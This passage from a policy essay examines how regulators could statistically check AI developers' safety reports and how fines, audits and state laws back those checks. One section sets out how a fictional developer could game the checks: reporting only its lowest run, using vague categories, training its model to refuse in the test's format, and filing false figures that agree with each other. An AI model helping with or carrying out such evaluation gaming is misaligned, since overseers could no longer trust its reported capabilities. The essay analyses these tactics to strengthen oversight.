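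There is a plausible innocent explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled with pretraining for two years. Its president had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements and had plenty of spare computing power to use on them. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it fits the dates well.

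The measurement could also have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into fragments, and the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small. A regulator could address much of this by requiring developers to identify the test set and method for every figure, and to remeasure an old model whenever either changes.

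A developer's past results are still a better baseline than its competitors' current ones, because companies make progress at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Comparing the two companies' growth rates would have made OpenAI look suspicious in one period and Anthropic in another. Comparing each company with its own past would have raised one question about each, at the time its growth rate changed.

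### Predicting one score from the others

A model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Epoch AI relies on this for its Capabilities Index, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. In simplified form:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes describe a method that can estimate a model's ability from any subset of benchmarks, so a regulator could leave out one score and predict it from the rest. The predicted score is 50% if the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and 73% if its ability is one unit higher. If the other tests implied 73% and the developer had filed 30%, the regulator would have a reason to ask why.

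The prediction needs a margin of error. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its index, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4.

Anthropic's figures are good enough for a worked example. They pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's own version of the index, which also uses the company's private tests and isn't comparable with the public one.

| Anthropic model, 2026 | Loss | Capability index |
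|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Suppose a regulator has the first six and wants to check the seventh. The straight line that best fits the six models rises by about 0.52 index points for every 0.001 fall in loss, so it predicts 184.8 for a loss of 0.225. The six points miss the line by about 2.01 on average, calculated like a standard deviation. The 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a new correct figure 95% of the time, is:

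184.8 ± 2.78 × 2.01 × √(1 + 1/6 + 1.01) = 184.8 ± 8.2

The multiplier would be 1.96 with a large sample but is 2.78 for a line fitted to six points. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, the 1/6 for uncertainty about the line's height, and the 1.01 for uncertainty about its slope. The uncertainty about the slope matters because 0.225 is outside the range of the first six.

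The reported 186.3 is well within the interval of about 177 to 193. The check would have caught the error if an employee had swapped two digits and filed 168.3, but not if they had filed 178.3.

The same line does not fit an older model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a loss of 0.279, for which the line predicts an index between 143 and 171. Its reported index was 140.5, so the check would flag a figure that nobody has reason to doubt. Anthropic's training methods had changed too much between the two periods for one line to fit both.

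Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, where 0 means no relation and −1 means one always falls as the other rises. It is −0.90 for the six Anthropic models but 0.08 for the four OpenAI models in the earlier table, where reinforcement learning caused most of the differences. A regulator should therefore refit its predictions often and expect them to be least reliable just after a new training method appears.

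Dangerous abilities may be harder to predict than general ones. For example, if a developer removes virology papers from its training data, its model should score unusually low on virology compared with other models of similar general ability. The score would be accurate, and the developer could explain it by citing its record of the safeguard.

### Two hundred models from ten companies

Comparing models or test runs instead of developers would also give a larger sample. The audit by Reuel and colleagues covered 5,816 models, about as many as there are listed companies. But models from the same developer share training data, testing software and often the same staff, so they don't provide independent evidence.

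Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279. For pretraining, these figures are closer to one observation recorded three times, though in a database they would look like strong agreement.

Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective number = models / (1 + (models per developer − 1) × correlation)

Here the correlation measures how much more alike one developer's models are than models in general. If ten developers each report on 20 models and the correlation is 0.5, the 200 models provide as much information as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19, independent models. At a correlation of 0.9, they provide as much as about 11. A test that treated them as 200 independent observations would greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

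Pooling can still help detect some errors. If 19 of a developer's models follow a pattern and the twentieth doesn't, the twentieth is worth checking. But if the developer counts a task as solved when any of ten tries succeeds, and does so for all 20 models, the scores will be consistent with each other and all too high. Repeating a test 50 times has the same limitation. It can reveal that one run crashed, but it can't reveal a mistake in the scoring rule, because every run repeats the mistake.

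### When staff can read everything

The SEC ranks companies because it can't read every filing closely. A regulator overseeing ten developers has 2,000 numbers to check. At a minute each, one person could check them all in about 33 hours, so there is little point in building a model to decide which developer's report to read first.

This is a strong argument against copying the SEC's ranking, and a small office should probably accept it. But someone who reads every number still has to know which ones are surprising. An index score of 168.3 doesn't look wrong by itself, and few officials would remember what a loss of 0.225 should imply. Software could show the developer's earlier figures and a predicted range beside each entry, and it would take far less work to build than the SEC's models.

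Ranking becomes useful again when checking is expensive. Reading a score takes a minute, but a paid outside tester may need weeks to repeat an evaluation. If the office could afford to repeat the evaluations behind 20 of the 2,000 results, it could choose the ten results furthest from their predictions and ten at random. If the random ten turned up as many errors as the others, the predictions wouldn't help much in choosing which results to check.

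## How could developers defeat the checks, and what would make false data costly?

A regulator that checks AI safety reports with software should expect developers to write for the software, as listed companies already do. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much of each company's audience was automated, partly by counting how often computer programs downloaded its filings. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily, and also changed their wording.

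Investors' software often judges the tone of a filing by counting negative words. Before 2011, programs could use general lists that counted words such as "liability", which is neutral in accounting. That year, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for finance. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer of the words on the new list, relative to words that only the older list counted as negative. This suggests that they adapted their wording to the software, because better news would probably have reduced their use of both kinds of words.

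Cao and colleagues found further support when BERT, a language model that processes words in context, became available in 2018. In the published version of their study, the effect was stronger at companies that needed to raise money and at those with less risk from lawsuits. Speech-analysis software also rated companies with many machine readers as sounding more positive and excited.

Choosing a milder word isn't fraud and doesn't change the accounts, but Cao and colleagues warned that this kind of feedback could lead to manipulation and collusion.

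The rounding test for earnings per share looks just as easy to beat. A company could pass the four-quarter version by leaving in one 4 a year, in a quarter when an extra cent wouldn't affect whether it met analysts' forecasts.

Managers can also switch to methods that a screen doesn't measure. Cohen, Dey and Lys reported in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American companies managed their earnings less through accruals and more through real changes to the business, such as cutting spending. A model that measured only accruals would have recorded an improvement because it would have missed the shift to other methods.

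### What software would notice

AI developers would have similar options, and software could notice some of them.

| What the developer does | What software could notice | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only its most favourable tests | A test that the developer had planned or had reported last time | Trial runs that nobody listed |
| Chooses "other" or writes vague descriptions | A high share of "other", or the same sentence in many records | A specific category that is wrong |
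| Leaves fields blank | Every blank | A false reason for the blank |
| Trains the model to look safe on the reported test | A gap between that score and related ones | The cause of the gap |
| Files false figures that agree with each other | Nothing, unless someone else reports the same fact | The falsehood |

A developer can mislead a regulator with real results by reporting only the favourable ones. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, can rule out a danger only if its model scores below 30% on a virology test, and the model's true ability is 33%. With 200 questions, the model has about a one-in-six chance of scoring below 30% by luck. If Larkfield draws five sets of questions from a large pool and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 60%. The log for the reported run would be real, so the regulator would need to know about the other four runs to detect the selection.

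Vague answers are easier to spot but harder to punish. Carmakers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire, and software can flag such phrases once an official knows to look for them. An AI developer might use a custom field to describe a break-in as "unexpected network activity". But that entry, like a custom tag in finance, could also be an honest attempt to describe something the standard fields don't cover.

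It is harder to judge whether a developer has trained its model for the reported measure. Larkfield could train its model to refuse questions in the test's "select all correct answers" format but still answer them in ordinary conversation. Kaplan raised a similar concern about perplexity. A second test in a different format might reveal the difference. But a low score could also be genuine, if the developer had removed virology papers from the training data.

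Comparing developers with each other can flag the wrong ones. If seven of ten count only their best run, the three more careful developers look like outliers.

The main limit of data checks is that they cannot detect consistent lies. If Larkfield reported 28 correct answers instead of 82, changed the score to 14%, recalculated the confidence interval as 9% to 19% and selected "threshold not reached", the filing would pass every check of its arithmetic and of whether it follows Larkfield's own safety rule. A free tool for checking reports before filing would help Larkfield find any entry it had forgotten to change.

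### Which checks to publish

The regulator should still publish its validation rules. Honest developers need them to correct mistakes, and keeping them secret would do little to stop a developer who can already make false figures agree with each other.

Secrecy is easier to justify for screening criteria, and the SEC keeps most of its criteria confidential. But a regulator overseeing ten developers would struggle to keep its criteria secret for long, because a developer that gets a question about the same field every year can guess what prompted it. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming and letting auditors define their own measures, instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen.

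Random selection is less vulnerable because developers can't tell in advance which tests will be repeated. This is true even if the regulator announces that it will repeat 20 tests a year, chosen by lottery after the reports arrive.

### What the law already provides

Random checks need evidence and consequences behind them, and present law provides only some of these.

| Remedy | Present law |
|---|---|
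| Reasons for blank fields | California makes developers justify redactions, but has no required fields for test settings |
| Retained test logs | California makes developers keep the full text of redacted documents for five years, but not their test logs |
| Repeat tests by government | The European Commission can run its own evaluations; US federal testing is voluntary |
| Independent audits | Illinois requires them from January 2028; California leaves them voluntary |
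| Protected whistleblowers | California has protections in force; Illinois adds its own in January 2027 |
| A named officer's signature | Not among the items in California's or New York's transparency reports |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |

Requiring reasons for blank fields is the cheapest remedy. It prevents silent omissions, though an official still has to question an implausible reason.

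### Logs and repeat tests

A developer can easily report a false score, but inventing 200 answers that support it is harder. A log of every question, answer and grade would let a tester regrade the answers.

The regulator needs to know that a log dates from the test and wasn't changed later. In the Interface case, employees gave the SEC documents that somebody had changed after the investigation began. Developers could prevent such doubts by filing a hash of each log on the day of the test. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. The regulator could store the hash without holding any hazardous answers. If it later asked for the log, it could confirm that nobody had altered it since the filing, although it couldn't tell whether the test was fair.

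Repeating a test provides stronger evidence. Suppose ten developers each report the results of ten tests for dangerous abilities, and a government tester repeats 20 of the 100 tests, chosen at random. If a developer files one false result, there is a 20% chance that the tester will repeat that test. If it files three, the chance that the tester will repeat at least one of them is about 49%.

With 200 fresh questions, the tester would easily detect that a score had been changed from 41% to 14%. The tester probably wouldn't detect a change from 33% to 29%, because two honest tests of that length often differ by four points, but that change would take Larkfield's model below its 30% threshold. Small changes near a threshold caused trouble in finance too, where a fraction of a cent was enough to meet a forecast. The log would help the tester detect small changes to a score, because the tester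 could re-mark the original answers.

For a repeat test, Larkfield would also have to keep the version of the model it tested, including the copy without refusal training, and give the tester access to it.

### Auditors

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but audits aren't required until a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same later date for the safety framework, which makes sense because auditors need a framework to check the company against.

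California's two bills on AI auditors became law on September 9, 2026. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes its framework as voluntary. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028, rather than creating the state commission that an earlier version proposed. These organizations are auditors whose expertise in assessing AI risks the agency has recognized. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one.

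AB 1405, the companion law, sets rules for auditors who check whether companies' internal controls comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may do this work (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must explain the basis for their results, disclose gaps in the evidence available to them, and keep their supporting documents for ten years. These rules would help a regulator that later doubted a result. But the auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require it to send the state a copy.

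The independence rules also have a gap. An auditor can't evaluate its own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. The people doing the audit can't negotiate for a job with the company while they work on it, but they could accept one the day after they finish. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year. Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California can follow their profession's rules instead.

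Even independent auditors may miss careful deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and claim that only the highest can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels weren't yet technically and organizationally feasible. They recommended that the leading developers aim for the second level in the near term, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and make them less reliant on the company's word. An auditor in 2028 will therefore probably still have to trust some of what the company provides.

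Auditors also need to know what to check. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best against a defined standard. Structured fields could help by defining terms such as "attempt" and "safeguards off", but the regulator would still need to decide which tests and safeguards are good enough.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes further protections in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its plan for a federal law. The government would do all the examinations at first. If enough qualified private auditors emerged, two would eventually examine each developer in each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Developers would pay into a government-run fund instead of paying auditors directly. A marked difference between the two auditors' findings would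 prompt a review. This system would give the regulator a second account of the same facts, which AI reports usually lack.

### Whistleblowers, signatures and fines

The decisive evidence in the Interface and Fulton cases was in internal messages, which employees see long before a regulator does. California protects some employees who report problems, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The act itself protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It should cover the person who ran a virology test but might not cover a colleague in sales who learned that somebody had changed the score, though California's general whistleblower law may protect that colleague.

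A named officer's signature would make it harder for a company to blame a false figure on confusion between teams. An officer who has to sign will also want to see the evidence first. But signatures don't always prevent misreporting. Interface rounded up its earnings in 2015, even though the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already required each listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its quarterly reports.

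Fines at the present level probably do little on their own to deter false reporting. A large developer under California's law has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue. Suppose an accurate score would delay a release by a month and cost the company $40 million. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the expected fine is only $200,000. The fine would have to be more than $200 million for lying to lose the company money on average.

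The true cost could be much higher. A prosecutor might count several false statements as separate violations, and customers might leave. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to a formal request. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $150 million.

Larger fines could make developers test less, because a developer that never runs a test can't misreport the result. A penalty for false data therefore has to come with a duty to run certain tests. It also shouldn't discourage corrections. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and failure to keep required records, but protect developers that find and correct their own filing errors in good faith. It would never penalize a developer just for making a truthful disclosure. California and New York already provide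 some of this protection by exempting reasonable, good-faith mistakes.

### Who would act on a flag?

Suppose software flags Larkfield's score of 14% because the model's other scores suggest it should be about 40%. In California, no agency has to check model reports, so the flag might not reach anyone in government. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but would need someone who can tell from a test log whether the score is right.

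Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) identifies the same weakness, describing dispersed functions with no dedicated regulatory body. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California partly chose this arrangement, and the State Assembly's analysis described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach".

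In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York is better placed because its new office can make rules and developers fund the office. An official there could ask Larkfield for an explanation, but would need a clear right to demand the logs if the answer was unconvincing.

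Hiring experts may be harder than funding them. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the Government Operations Agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If an expert cost the state $250,000 a year, $5 million would pay for 20 of them, more than enough to check the reports of ten developers. But the state would have to compete for them with AI companies. For example, an adviser on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues has since joined OpenAI.

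Under ARI's plan, federal evaluation teams would test the models, and a separate federal team would examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks. Testers might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, and examiners might find that the company had never run a test it promised. Incident reports and whistleblowers could prompt extra examinations. A discrepancy in the data could reasonably prompt one too, if someone had first asked the developer about it.

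### The case against forms

Critics of structured reporting worry that developers will treat a completed form as proof of safety. A company could fill in 200 fields perfectly while its staff ignored a danger that no field covered. Auditors see far more than a form records, yet Brundage and colleagues warn that even auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

Forms also take time from people who could be making models safer. If each of 200 fields took ten minutes, a report would take about 33 hours, which is manageable for a large developer. The greater danger is that managers start choosing tests because the form has fields for them. A researcher who notices a model behaving strangely might then spend two weeks rerunning an old biology test instead of investigating, and no filing would show that the investigation had been skipped.

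Fast progress makes this worse. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, argues that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately, even when legislators pass them quickly. He also notes doubts about whether AI oversight is possible or affordable. An outdated form could be worse than none if officials checked only the dangers it lists.

But developers can do all of this in prose too. They can leave out an unfavorable test, describe a weak safeguard confidently, or spend weeks polishing a report that nobody can compare with the last one. A form makes some of these evasions visible, because an official can count blank fields and uses of "other", as researchers did for online platforms in the EU.

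This reply is convincing for omissions and vague answers, but less so for distorted priorities, since a fixed list of fields probably influences which tests a company runs more than an open request for prose does. A regulator can limit the damage by keeping the form short, accepting data directly from the developer's test software, and leaving space for dangers the form doesn't list. It could also record which fields officials use and drop any that haven't led to a question or decision in two years.
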